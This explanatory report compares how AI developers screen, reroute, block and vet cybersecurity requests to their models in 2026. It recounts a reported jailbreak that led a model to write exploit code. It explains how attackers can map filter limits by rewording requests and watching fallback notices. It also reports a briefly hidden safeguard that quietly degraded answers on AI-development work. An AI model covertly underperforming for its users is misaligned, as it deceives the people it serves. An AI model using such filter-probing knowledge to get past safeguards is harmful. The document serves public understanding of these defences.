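The table applies the rules described above to eight tasks. The Fable column is based on the four categories, the Opus column on Anthropic's help articles, the Astra column on OpenAI's launch announcement, and the Argon column on press accounts of Google's launches. "Advertised" means that Google presents the task as something the model can do, which is weaker than a rule permitting it.

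| Task | Claude Fable 5 (from July 2026) | Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 (July to September 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a known flaw | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Advertised |
| Analyse malware | Allowed | Not named | Planned for approved defenders | Not named |
| Scan a public host | Sometimes blocked | Not named | Not named | Not named |
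| Find a new flaw in one's own code | Blocked if other models could not find it | Allowed for source code, blocked for binaries | Code review allowed | Advertised |
| Write a proof-of-concept exploit | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Move through a network in an authorised test | Blocked | Blocked | Not named | Not named |
| Evade antivirus software | Blocked | Not named | Not named | Not named |
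| Write ransomware | Blocked | Blocked | Not named | Not named |

"Not named" means that the task does not appear in the rules used for that column. The developer may still block it. OpenAI's usage policies also apply, and Google's broad rule against facilitating cyberattacks would presumably cover ransomware. Anthropic has more blocked cells because it names more tasks, so the count does not show that it is the strictest developer.

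The developers agree most clearly on exploits. Their rules on finding flaws differ much more, so a maintainer could get a different result from each model with the same code. Fable 5 and Astra also differ on malware analysis, which is surprising because this work is mostly defensive. Anthropic treated it as safe for everyone, while OpenAI linked it to looser safeguards for approved users.

Some ordinary tasks still don't fit clearly into any row. For example, the maintainer of the faulty image program from the first section may want a file that makes the program crash, to confirm that the flaw is real. Such a file is more than a code review but less than a working exploit, and neither Anthropic's categories nor OpenAI's launch announcement makes clear whether the model should produce it.

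### Judging by task or by uplift

Most of these rules classify a request by the type of task. Users can learn such rules, outsiders can test them, and the developer does not need to know what every other model can do. But one type of task can include both trivial and very dangerous requests.

The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 began when Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Anthropic names eight other models that could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models.

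On this evidence, Fable 5 had given attackers almost nothing they could not already get. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in this result, because its most capable public model was off the market at the time. It still went on to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, accepting that this would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Judged by uplift alone, there was little reason to block the behaviour, but a rule based on the type of task blocks exploit code however easy it is to obtain.

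A rule based on task types can also be too permissive. Anthropic classifies fixing a known flaw as benign, even though a patch can help an attacker write an exploit.

Judging requests by uplift avoids blocking help that is already freely available. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives the example of a model that a user has tricked into finding Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. When no other tool could find the flaw, this would have given an attacker a real advantage. Today the same result would give no advantage because every scanner detects the flaw.

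That also makes the rule unstable. A developer has to keep comparing its model with others, because a request it should block in June may be acceptable by September. Anthropic could run the comparison on eight models after the Amazon report because it had two weeks and a handful of flaws to check, but a classifier has to decide during the conversation. If every developer permits whatever rival models can already do, the least restricted widely available model effectively sets the limit for all of them.

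Checking whether another model could find the same flaw also doesn't account for differences in speed and cost. Suppose two models can find the same hundred flaws, but one takes an afternoon and the other takes a month of expert supervision. The faster model may enable many more attacks without finding anything new, and OpenAI's High threshold exists largely because of such increases in attack volume. Anthropic's draft jailbreak scale gives weight to speeding up experts, but the company's published rule on flaw-finding depends mainly on whether other models could find the flaw too.

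Anthropic's uplift rule also limits defenders. Other frontier models had missed the flaw that Argon found in hospital software, so under the rule Fable 5 should not find that kind of flaw for an ordinary user. Yet a hospital or its software supplier may have no other way to find such a flaw before an attacker does. These defenders therefore need vetted access most for the flaws that other models miss.

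## What happens when misuse is suspected?

When Anthropic's classifiers flag a cyber request, a less capable Claude model usually answers it and the user sees a notice. OpenAI introduced a similar system in February 2026, but on later models it withholds the answer. It also restricts accounts that repeatedly trigger its monitors. Google trained Gemini 4 Argon to refuse dangerous requests and can stop a conversation that becomes problematic.

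As of autumn 2026, Anthropic's help pages on these measures refer to fallback and switching models, while OpenAI's refer to rerouting, additional checks and temporarily revoked access. Neither company uses the word "rollback" in these pages.

The procedures would differ in how they handled the maintainer of the faulty image program asking for a working exploit to convince colleagues that the flaw is serious.

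### OpenAI: from rerouting to blocking

On GPT-5.3-Codex, a fast classifier first checked only whether the request concerned cybersecurity. If it did, a slower model called the safety reasoner compared the exchange with a list of threats. OpenAI distinguished between low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions. Complex exploitation techniques counted as high-risk dual use, while chaining exploits against someone else's system counted as a harmful action.

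OpenAI sent some of the high-risk traffic to an older model, GPT-5.2. The user still got an answer, but from a model with weaker cyber skills. GPT-5.2 was not harmless, since its Thinking version had solved 47% of the Cyber Range scenarios, compared with 80% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

The downgrade could outlast the request that caused it because OpenAI at first applied these checks to whole accounts. Affected developers could get GPT-5.3-Codex back by joining OpenAI's vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. The company recognised that the programme would not suit everyone and planned to check single requests instead in most cases. At first, only an early test version of the Codex command-line tool displayed a notice of the downgrade, though OpenAI promised to add one to its other clients within days. Developers using the programming interface (API) could find the name of the responding model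 in their logs.

By June, OpenAI had a different procedure for GPT-5.6. It ran an extra automated check while the user waited, then either let the answer continue or replaced it with the message "This content can't be shown". During the check, Codex could offer the user the choice to retry the request on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster, less capable model that did not go through the extra check but still had OpenAI's other safeguards.

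The late July version of OpenAI's help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer mentions the retry. It advises blocked users to narrow the request, focus on a defensive outcome and leave out unnecessary exploit details, but warns that rewording does not change whether OpenAI allows the task.

OpenAI describes two sets of filters for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September. In some higher-risk settings, probes monitor the model's internal calculations while it writes. If they detect a pattern that often precedes harmful content, the system pauses the output until a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. Every conversation also goes through the two-stage monitor that OpenAI introduced in February, which on Astra blocks high-risk answers. For users without trusted access, the blocked material includes large-scale automated vulnerability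 research and the development of chained exploits.

These descriptions of GPT-5.6 and Astra do not mention February's automatic rerouting, so blocking seems to have replaced it on newer models. It is unclear when that happened, or whether OpenAI still reroutes traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex. As of 30 November 2026, OpenAI applied what it calls standard safeguards to ordinary users of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and warned that vetted customers might still see cyber safety messages.

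In February, the maintainer might have received GPT-5.2's attempt at an exploit, but in September they would probably receive no exploit.

### Anthropic: a weaker model answers

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, as of October 2026 the classifiers on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 checked everything the model read, not just the user's messages, as they did on Opus 5. So the maintainer might trigger a fallback without asking for an exploit, for example by attaching a bug report that contains one.

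If a classifier flags the request as offensive cyber work, Claude runs it again on Opus 4.8 in the same conversation. At launch in June, flagged biology requests also went to Opus 4.8. By August, Anthropic had moved those to the newer Opus 5, but cyber requests still went to Opus 4.8 in October. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also fall back to Opus 4.8 for cyber requests, so users of any of these four models could end up with the same weaker one. Fable 5.2 also falls back to an earlier Opus model.

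Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company uses a weaker model, Opus 5, instead of refusing. Opus 5 can still help an honest user but cannot give a malicious one as much assistance as Fable 5. The same reasoning presumably applies to cyber requests, though Opus 4.8 can still give an attacker meaningful help. In Anthropic's own tests after the Amazon report, Opus 4.8 found the same flaws as Fable 5.

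Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards. Anthropic's July rules for its Opus and Sonnet models blocked exploit writing, so the maintainer may well get a second block instead of a weaker exploit. The fallback helps most with requests that Fable's classifiers block because of their wider safety margin but that Opus may answer, such as an innocent question about an old vulnerability.

After a fallback, the user sees a notice, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the weaker model, so Opus 4.8 will also handle later requests that have nothing to do with security, such as helping the maintainer redesign the program's menus. The maintainer can switch back at any time, but the flagged message remains in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* suggests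 editing that message before retrying.

Users can also turn automatic switching off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the request or send it to a weaker model.

### Fallback through the API

Companies that build their own products on Claude have to set up the fallback themselves. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains how this worked when Anthropic launched the model in June.

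If a classifier blocked a request, the API returned HTTP status code 200, which normally means success, and gave "refusal" as the reason the answer stopped. It usually added a category, such as "cyber". A program that checked only for error codes would miss the refusal.

Developers could add a fallback setting to each request so that the API would retry it on Opus 4.8 if it was blocked. They could not apply the setting to a whole account, so if they left it out of one part of a program, blocked requests from that part ended in refusals. Resending the same request to Fable did not help, because the blocked material was still in the conversation.

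If Fable had already written part of its answer when the classifier intervened, the API kept that part and Opus continued from it. This is convenient for honest users, but it leaves an attacker with whatever Fable wrote before the block. On Astra, OpenAI tries to limit this problem by pausing the answer when its probes detect that harmful content may be coming.

Once a conversation had fallen back, later requests could go straight to Opus without a new marker in the answer, so developers had to check the usage record to be certain which model had replied. Developers also decided whether to tell their users about the switch, so a product built on Claude might not show the clear notice that appears in Anthropic's own apps.

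In a product that runs several agents at once, only the agent that received the refusal moved to Opus. The others stayed on Fable, the stronger model, and the classifiers kept checking their requests. This limited the disruption from a mistaken flag, but it also let the rest of a job continue on Fable after a correct one.

Switching models also affects the price. Anthropic can store the processed text of a long conversation, and rereading it then costs a tenth of the normal input price. But the stored copy works only for one model, and creating another usually costs 1.25 or 2 times the normal price. Bricken and colleagues said Anthropic would charge the lower rate for fallbacks. For a conversation that normally costs $1 to process, the customer would pay 10 cents when it moved to Opus, instead of $1.25 or $2. Developers who ran the retry in their own software had five minutes to claim this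 discount.

By October, Anthropic's charges for blocked requests depended on the type of request. It charged nothing for a cyber request that its classifiers stopped before the model produced any output. If the block came later, the customer paid for the input and the partial answer, and separately for the weaker model's answer, with a credit for the lost stored copy.

Anthropic charged for requests it blocked immediately in biology, AI development and attempts to extract a model's reasoning, but not in cyber. It said charging would disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that these categories had its lowest false-positive rates as of September. Its cyber classifiers evidently blocked harmless requests more often. Not charging for blocked cyber requests spares honest users from paying for those mistakes, but also makes it cheaper to test where the cyber limits lie.

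### Google

Google initially relied mainly on limiting access. On 30 September, Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company was withholding Argon from the public for the time being. Argon's monitoring, which can stop a conversation, is closer to OpenAI's blocking than to Anthropic's fallback. It is unclear whether Google ever passes a flagged request to a weaker Gemini model, what it tells the user, or how many flags it takes before Google restricts an account.

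### What attackers keep and honest users lose

The developers' responses affect attackers and legitimate users in different ways:

| Response | What an attacker still gets | What an honest user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or withheld answer | Another chance to ask | The answer |
| Visible fallback | The weaker model's help, and a sign that the filter reacted | Some quality, perhaps for the rest of the conversation |
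| Hidden fallback | The weaker model's help | Some quality, without knowing it |
| Halted task | Everything the agent did before it stopped | Unfinished work and the time needed to restart it |
| Review after the answer | The full answer | Some privacy |
| Account restriction | Whatever the restricted account still allows | Advanced help, possibly for unrelated projects |
| Ban | Nothing more from that account | All access, unless an appeal succeeds |

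If a request is flagged by mistake, the user is usually better off with an answer from a weaker model than with a refusal. The maintainer who asks about an old vulnerability still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, and it may be just as good. This makes Anthropic's wide safety margin easier to tolerate. But when the flag is correct, a refusal gives the attacker less help, because even a weaker model may help with some steps.

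Halting a task can be much more disruptive than refusing a single request. An agent may have worked for hours before a monitor stops it, and the user then has to find out what it finished and what it left half done. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might interrupt long-running tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. An attacker's task is interrupted too, but the attacker keeps any flaws or passwords the agent has already found.

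Reviewing records afterwards does not interrupt honest work, so it is attractive for ambiguous requests. Developers need a faster response to the most dangerous ones.

### Should a fallback be visible?

Telling users that a weaker model has answered their request keeps honest users informed, but it also helps attackers test the filter. An attacker who sends twenty versions of a request and gets a notice with each fallback knows exactly which versions passed, and can work out roughly where the limit lies. Without notices, the attacker has to judge from the answers which model wrote them. This is harder, because a weaker model may answer an easy version just as well, and a strong model sometimes answers poorly. A patient attacker could still learn something by comparing many answers, so hiding the fallback slows this kind of testing but does not prevent it.

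Hiding a switch to a weaker model also deceives the people the developer wants to help. If a maintainer asks the best available model to look for flaws and the developer secretly substitutes a weaker one, a report of "no flaws found" may give false confidence. A researcher testing the stronger model would unknowingly publish results for the weaker one. Users who do not know about the switch cannot report it as a mistake, so the developer hears about fewer of its false positives.

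In June 2026, Anthropic tried a hidden safeguard for AI development, not cybersecurity. According to the launch documentation for Fable 5, the model would become less effective at requests aimed at developing frontier language models, without notifying the user. The policy caused an outcry, and by 11 June Anthropic had told WIRED that it would make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) collects the company's statements.

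Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden safeguard can target a narrower range of requests, so Anthropic had been able to release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives. The company now considered this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as cyber and biology requests already did, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should stop restricting AI development altogether.

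Hiding the safeguard had an advantage. If attackers cannot easily find the edge of a filter, the developer can use a smaller safety margin. But the users who benefit from the smaller margin cannot check how small it is or whether the developer has degraded their answers.

By October, Anthropic described the visible safeguard as narrow too. It covered tasks such as designing specialised AI chips and building infrastructure for training a model across many machines. If that description is accurate, a visible filter can be narrowed over time, and the main advantage of hiding it was speed.

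### Restrictions on accounts

Blocked users can usually reword a request and try again. This lets honest users correct a mistake, but it also gives attackers repeated chances. Developers can respond by looking at what an account does over time.

OpenAI had a system for responding to suspected misuse from the start. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI recorded strikes against accounts and sent some cases to human experts. Users who frequently did high-risk dual-use work had to verify their identity to keep access to the model's advanced cyber abilities.

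A single flag was weak evidence of wrongdoing. When OpenAI tested its safety reasoner on deliberately difficult examples, the system caught 88.8% of the risky answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were risky. OpenAI had accepted more false alarms in order to catch more dangerous exchanges. These figures do not measure how often the system was wrong in ordinary use, where most requests are easier to judge but far fewer are dangerous. Still, they are a good reason not to ban anyone after one flag. OpenAI also acknowledged that false alarms add to reviewers' work and can delay the discovery of real attackers.

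In June, OpenAI added a temporary restriction for accounts with many potentially risky requests. Every request from these accounts to GPT-5.6 Sol or its sister model Terra could go through the extra check, even if it had nothing to do with security. OpenAI planned to share this status between ChatGPT and Codex, so a security project in one could slow down ordinary writing in the other. The restriction had no fixed length, and new risky activity could extend it. Users could report a mistake, but a report did not immediately lift the checks.

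The late July version of the page omits these account-level checks and the Luna retry. OpenAI may have dropped them or only shortened the page, but it kept account-level restrictions.

When OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, it switches Astra to a second, stricter refusal boundary built in during training. OpenAI says the model then refuses most of the dual-use tasks it would normally allow.

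For these accounts, OpenAI also gives its monitors more context so they can detect patterns across conversations. A user might map a company's network in one conversation, look for a flaw in its server software in another, and make an exploit more reliable in a third. Requests that could each pass on their own look much more like preparation for an attack when seen together, although an authorised penetration test could look the same.

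OpenAI chooses among several responses, depending on the product and the circumstances. It may:

- monitor the account more closely
- block more of its requests
- prompt the user to apply for trusted access
- remove access to the most advanced cyber abilities
- suspend or ban the account

The system card's list of responses doesn't include a promise to notify the user each time. Someone whose account moves to the stricter boundary may notice only that Astra has started refusing more work, and may blame the model. An unannounced move would have some of the same drawbacks as a hidden fallback.

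OpenAI's API restrictions can affect people who have done nothing suspicious. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily revoke access to models rated High or Critical once suspicious activity passes a threshold. Further requests then return the error code "cyber_policy". The page mentions a seven-day period, and customers who need access sooner can appeal to OpenAI's support staff.

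Suppose a company offers a programming assistant to 10,000 people and one of them tries to attack a bank. If OpenAI cannot tell which user sent each request, it may cut off the whole company. To avoid this, the company can label each request with a safety identifier, a code that distinguishes each end user. OpenAI can then cut off only the person responsible, after human review and warnings.

When OpenAI has agreed not to retain a customer's data, it may also return errors for individual suspicious requests, sometimes in the middle of an answer. This is presumably because it cannot review stored conversations later.

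OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a harsher penalty for misusing GPT-5. If OpenAI is highly confident that an end user has violated its policies, it blocks that person's safety identifier from all future GPT-5 requests. OpenAI says it currently cannot unblock an individual identifier, so a mistaken block is hard to correct.

Appeals may not give users much explanation. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, a user disputed a warning. A reply suggested that an HTML and CSS editor the user had built might have triggered the automated system, but said only a manual review could confirm this. It directed the user to OpenAI's appeal form and warned that details of the detection might not be available. One user's account does not show how common such mistakes are. As with the fallback notices, a fuller explanation would help honest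 users avoid another warning but would also help attackers avoid detection.

Anthropic also considers an account's trustworthiness, but its help pages on fallback do not list the signals it uses, so users cannot tell what would improve their account's standing.

Those help pages cover blocked requests and do not describe a series of account penalties or a way to appeal a ban, though Anthropic may still have such procedures. Users whom the cyber classifiers repeatedly block can send feedback or apply for the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic's vetting scheme for security work. OpenAI also directs many flagged users to vetting. Vetting lets both companies correct false positives without loosening their filters for everyone.

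## Who gets the less restricted versions, and how are they vetted?

As of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let individual researchers and organisations apply for looser cyber restrictions. Someone who proves their identity and describes their security work can get help with tasks that the public versions often block, such as analysing malware. Help with attacking systems requires more vetting, and Anthropic works with the US government to review applicants for its least restricted tier.

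OpenAI started in February with an identity check for individuals, while Anthropic started in April by giving its strongest model to organisations it had picked. Their programmes have since become much more alike.

### OpenAI: from identity checks to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals went through an automated identity check, and companies could request access for a whole team through their OpenAI representative. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only programme. OpenAI prohibited even vetted users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and running destructive or unauthorised tests.

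In April, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a separately trained model for vetted users. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported that the model refused legitimate security work less often than the standard GPT-5.4 and could reverse-engineer binaries. OpenAI was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but it reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tiers and began with a small group.

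These users might also have to give up zero data retention, under which the developer does not store a customer's prompts and answers. OpenAI was most concerned about customers who reached the model through another company's platform, because it could see less about who they were and what they wanted.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May, according to HaystackID. CyberMaterial reported that only about 30 partners could use an updated version in June, though OpenAI planned to admit more. The programme as a whole was growing at the time.

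OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, on 10 August. Blue gives defenders OpenAI's general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that normally screen cyber requests. Red gives them models trained specifically for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

For offensive work, removing the filters makes very little difference. OpenAI measured how often each version completed advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login:

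| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue users still get a model trained to refuse these requests. They benefit on defensive tasks that the model would answer but the filters might block. OpenAI recommends Blue for most defenders and lists finding flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches among its uses. The maintainer of the faulty image program who wants a working exploit would probably need Red.

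Red's advantage comes partly from fewer refusals and partly from better skills. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on ExploitGym, but did worse on an internal test of finding flaws and reporting them. OpenAI thinks this was because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

Both tiers are open to individuals and organisations. OpenAI checks applicants' identity and account security, requires legal declarations, restricts use to approved purposes and monitors users' activity. Since 1 September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a physical login device, so that a stolen password is not enough to take over an account.

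According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers in September, rather than immediately giving everyone in Daybreak full access. The company acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate defensive work.

GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, followed on 5 November. It went first to selected Daybreak Red customers, including Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reported. OpenAI planned to extend it to all approved Red customers over the following weeks. By default, API requests must come from OpenAI-approved networks. The company also checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do, and limits requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure.

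According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI added identity and account security requirements for the new model. Vetted users accept monitoring, but they can still opt out of having their Daybreak use train OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's Daybreak Red Team product is separate from its Daybreak Red tier, despite the similar names. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes Daybreak Red Team as a product in which AI agents test a customer's web applications within set boundaries. It had its own early-access programme in November.

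### Anthropic: from Project Glasswing to open applications

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April to give selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits.

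The partners could scan their own software and open-source code for flaws and run penetration tests on their systems. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It wanted to develop safeguards for a less capable Opus model first, because mistakes there would do less harm.

The Cyber Verification Program started later that month for professionals outside Glasswing. It loosened the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet but did not include Mythos. In July, applying was free, and Anthropic required participants to let it retain their data. API customers with zero data retention could set up a separate workspace for their security work.

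On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Glasswing. They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and many suppliers of software that other organisations rely on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners an attack could affect more than 100 million people. A week later, Anthropic offered organisations using Mythos Preview an upgrade to Mythos 5.

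On 6 October, Anthropic combined the two programmes. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work", so security professionals need another route. The new Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Mythos is now available in all three, and existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access.

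In April, only about 50 organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos. By December, an independent researcher on a paid plan could apply for Mythos 5.2, although Pro subscribers need usage credits to run it. The researcher would get it with Defense Access restrictions, whereas Glasswing members have the least restricted tier.

### How Anthropic vets each tier

**Defense Access** covers malware analysis, responding to break-ins, writing detection rules, and confirming and prioritising flaws. Under Anthropic's published rules as of 2 December, an individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both must describe their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

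Organisations must also attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key works like a password for software, so anyone who steals one may be able to use the model. From 15 December, Anthropic will require login methods that resist phishing and will no longer allow long-lived keys.

The tier has no default limit on users. On Team plans, approval covers everyone in the organisation, including people who do no security work. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's advice to treat the access like any other privileged account and give it only to those who need it.

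**Red Team Access** also allows penetration testing, exploit development and building offensive tools. Only organisations can apply, and each can have up to 75 users. They must attest to background checks, organisation-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

Applicants must also show that they do this work professionally. An established testing firm might show a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw. A smaller firm can instead show at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent client reference or redacted report. A company's own red team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic aims to complete these reviews in two weeks, but high demand was causing delays in December.

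**Specialized Access** is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight software and interbank payment networks. An organisation that runs a power grid does not qualify without this authorisation. Applicants must also explain what they need to do that Red Team Access does not allow. Each organisation can have up to 25 users. Anthropic has no target time for a decision because it reviews every applicant in depth with the US government.

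Anthropic's instructions for the two upper tiers are inconsistent about API keys. The application requirements call for replacing the keys every seven days, but the setup instructions require administrators to turn them off.

Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock services offline, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported that Red Team users also face automatic blocks on activities such as deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems. The programme loosens only cyber safeguards, so vetted security researchers still face the usual restrictions on biology.

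Participants normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. For Mythos, the default period is 30 days, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026). Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep zero data retention for internal work.

Passing an identity check does not guarantee approval. In October, Anthropic listed other reasons it might deny an organisation access, including the risk that a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are sensible, but assessing them requires judgement, and an applicant can do little about the country it operates in.

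### What vetting changes in practice

Anthropic tested how much each tier lets a user do. It ran Opus 5.5 five times on each of the ten attack tasks in CyScenarioBench, using the safeguards for different levels of access. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reported the results:

| Access | Trials blocked at some point | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
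| No verified access | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The model completed 67.6% of the tasks with no safeguards, about the same as the 68% it completed with Red Team Access. Anthropic concluded from the test that it could safely share advanced skills with more defenders.

The test supports that conclusion for Defense Access. If an attacker took over a Defense account, the classifiers would probably interrupt a long attack, although four trials still got through. For Red Team Access, the test shows that approved professionals can work without interruption, but the classifiers would not stop an impostor from doing the same tasks. With Red Team Access, safety therefore depends on vetting, account security, monitoring, and the remaining blocks on the most destructive acts.

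OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers differ just as sharply. The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI counted completed requests while Anthropic measured whether the model finished whole attacks.

### Giving people the results without the model

A developer can also let defenders benefit from a strong model without letting them prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest arrangement because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack. A user who receives only a suggested patch has far less opportunity to do this.

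On 21 August, Anthropic therefore began running Claude Security scans on Mythos 5. Enterprise customers can use the product to scan their own code and get a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they get no general access to Mythos. In October, Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. For the maintainer of the image program, these scans might be more useful than an account with fewer restrictions.

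Limiting the output reduces the risk but does not remove it, since an attacker could learn a lot from a precise description of an unpatched flaw. Claude Security is meant for code the customer owns, but ownership is hard to check for open-source code, which anyone can copy.

Other companies can build similar services, but a vetted firm needs separate approval before using the less restricted models for customers. As of December, Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the firm's own staff operate the model and review the results, and for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

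OpenAI also lets partners use its cyber models in security products and client work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* named Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among these partners. Such partnerships may help hospitals and small utilities that could not run the models themselves, but OpenAI and Anthropic must then rely partly on their partners to prevent misuse.

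### Google's restricted releases

Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a specialised version of its Flash model, on 2 September. Four weeks later it announced Gemini 4 Argon, which it withheld from the public at first but had released generally by mid-October. Anthropic took longer to get from Mythos Preview in April to Fable 5 in June.

### The tiers compared

The table covers the programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic lift restrictions for vetted users. The Daybreak rules date from August to November 2026, and Anthropic's from October to December.

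| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | What it unlocks | What stays restricted | What users accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Daybreak Blue** (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Identity, account security, legal declaration | General models without the usual cyber filters | Requests the model is trained to refuse | Monitoring; hardware keys for individuals |
| **Daybreak Red** (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | As for Blue, with extra requirements for GPT-6 Cyber | Specially trained cyber models | On GPT-6 Cyber, requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure | Monitoring; approved networks by default for GPT-6 Cyber's API |
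| **Defense Access** (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Identity, security work, account security | Fewer blocks on defensive work | Penetration testing and exploit development | Data retention, unless exempt |
| **Red Team Access** (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Professional evidence, background checks, device and network controls | Authorised attacks and exploit development | Ransomware deployment, tests of high-risk safety systems | Data retention, unless exempt |
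| **Specialized Access** (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government, managed devices | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure | Activities prohibited in every tier | Data retention, unless exempt |

The biggest difference for individuals is in offensive work. An independent maintainer can apply for Daybreak Red, but not for Anthropic's Red Team Access. With Defense Access, the maintainer could get help confirming that a flaw is real, but developing a full exploit requires Red Team Access.

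### A short list or open applications?

Anthropic designed Glasswing to give defenders time. In June, the company expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without adequate safeguards. If the maintainers of the most widely used software could fix its flaws first, everyone who used it would be safer, so a short list of participants can protect many people.

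Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and ETV Bharat notes that they classified their findings in different ways. The total doesn't show how many flaws the partners fixed or how many they would have found with other tools.

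In *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), OpenAI argued against restricting such models to a very small group. Attackers can already do real harm with less capable models, it said, so defenders should not have to wait for the best ones. Many defenders work for local governments, hospitals, schools and water companies that would not be on a list of the most important software makers. OpenAI wanted to vet people by objective criteria and require stronger checks as the models became more capable or permissive.

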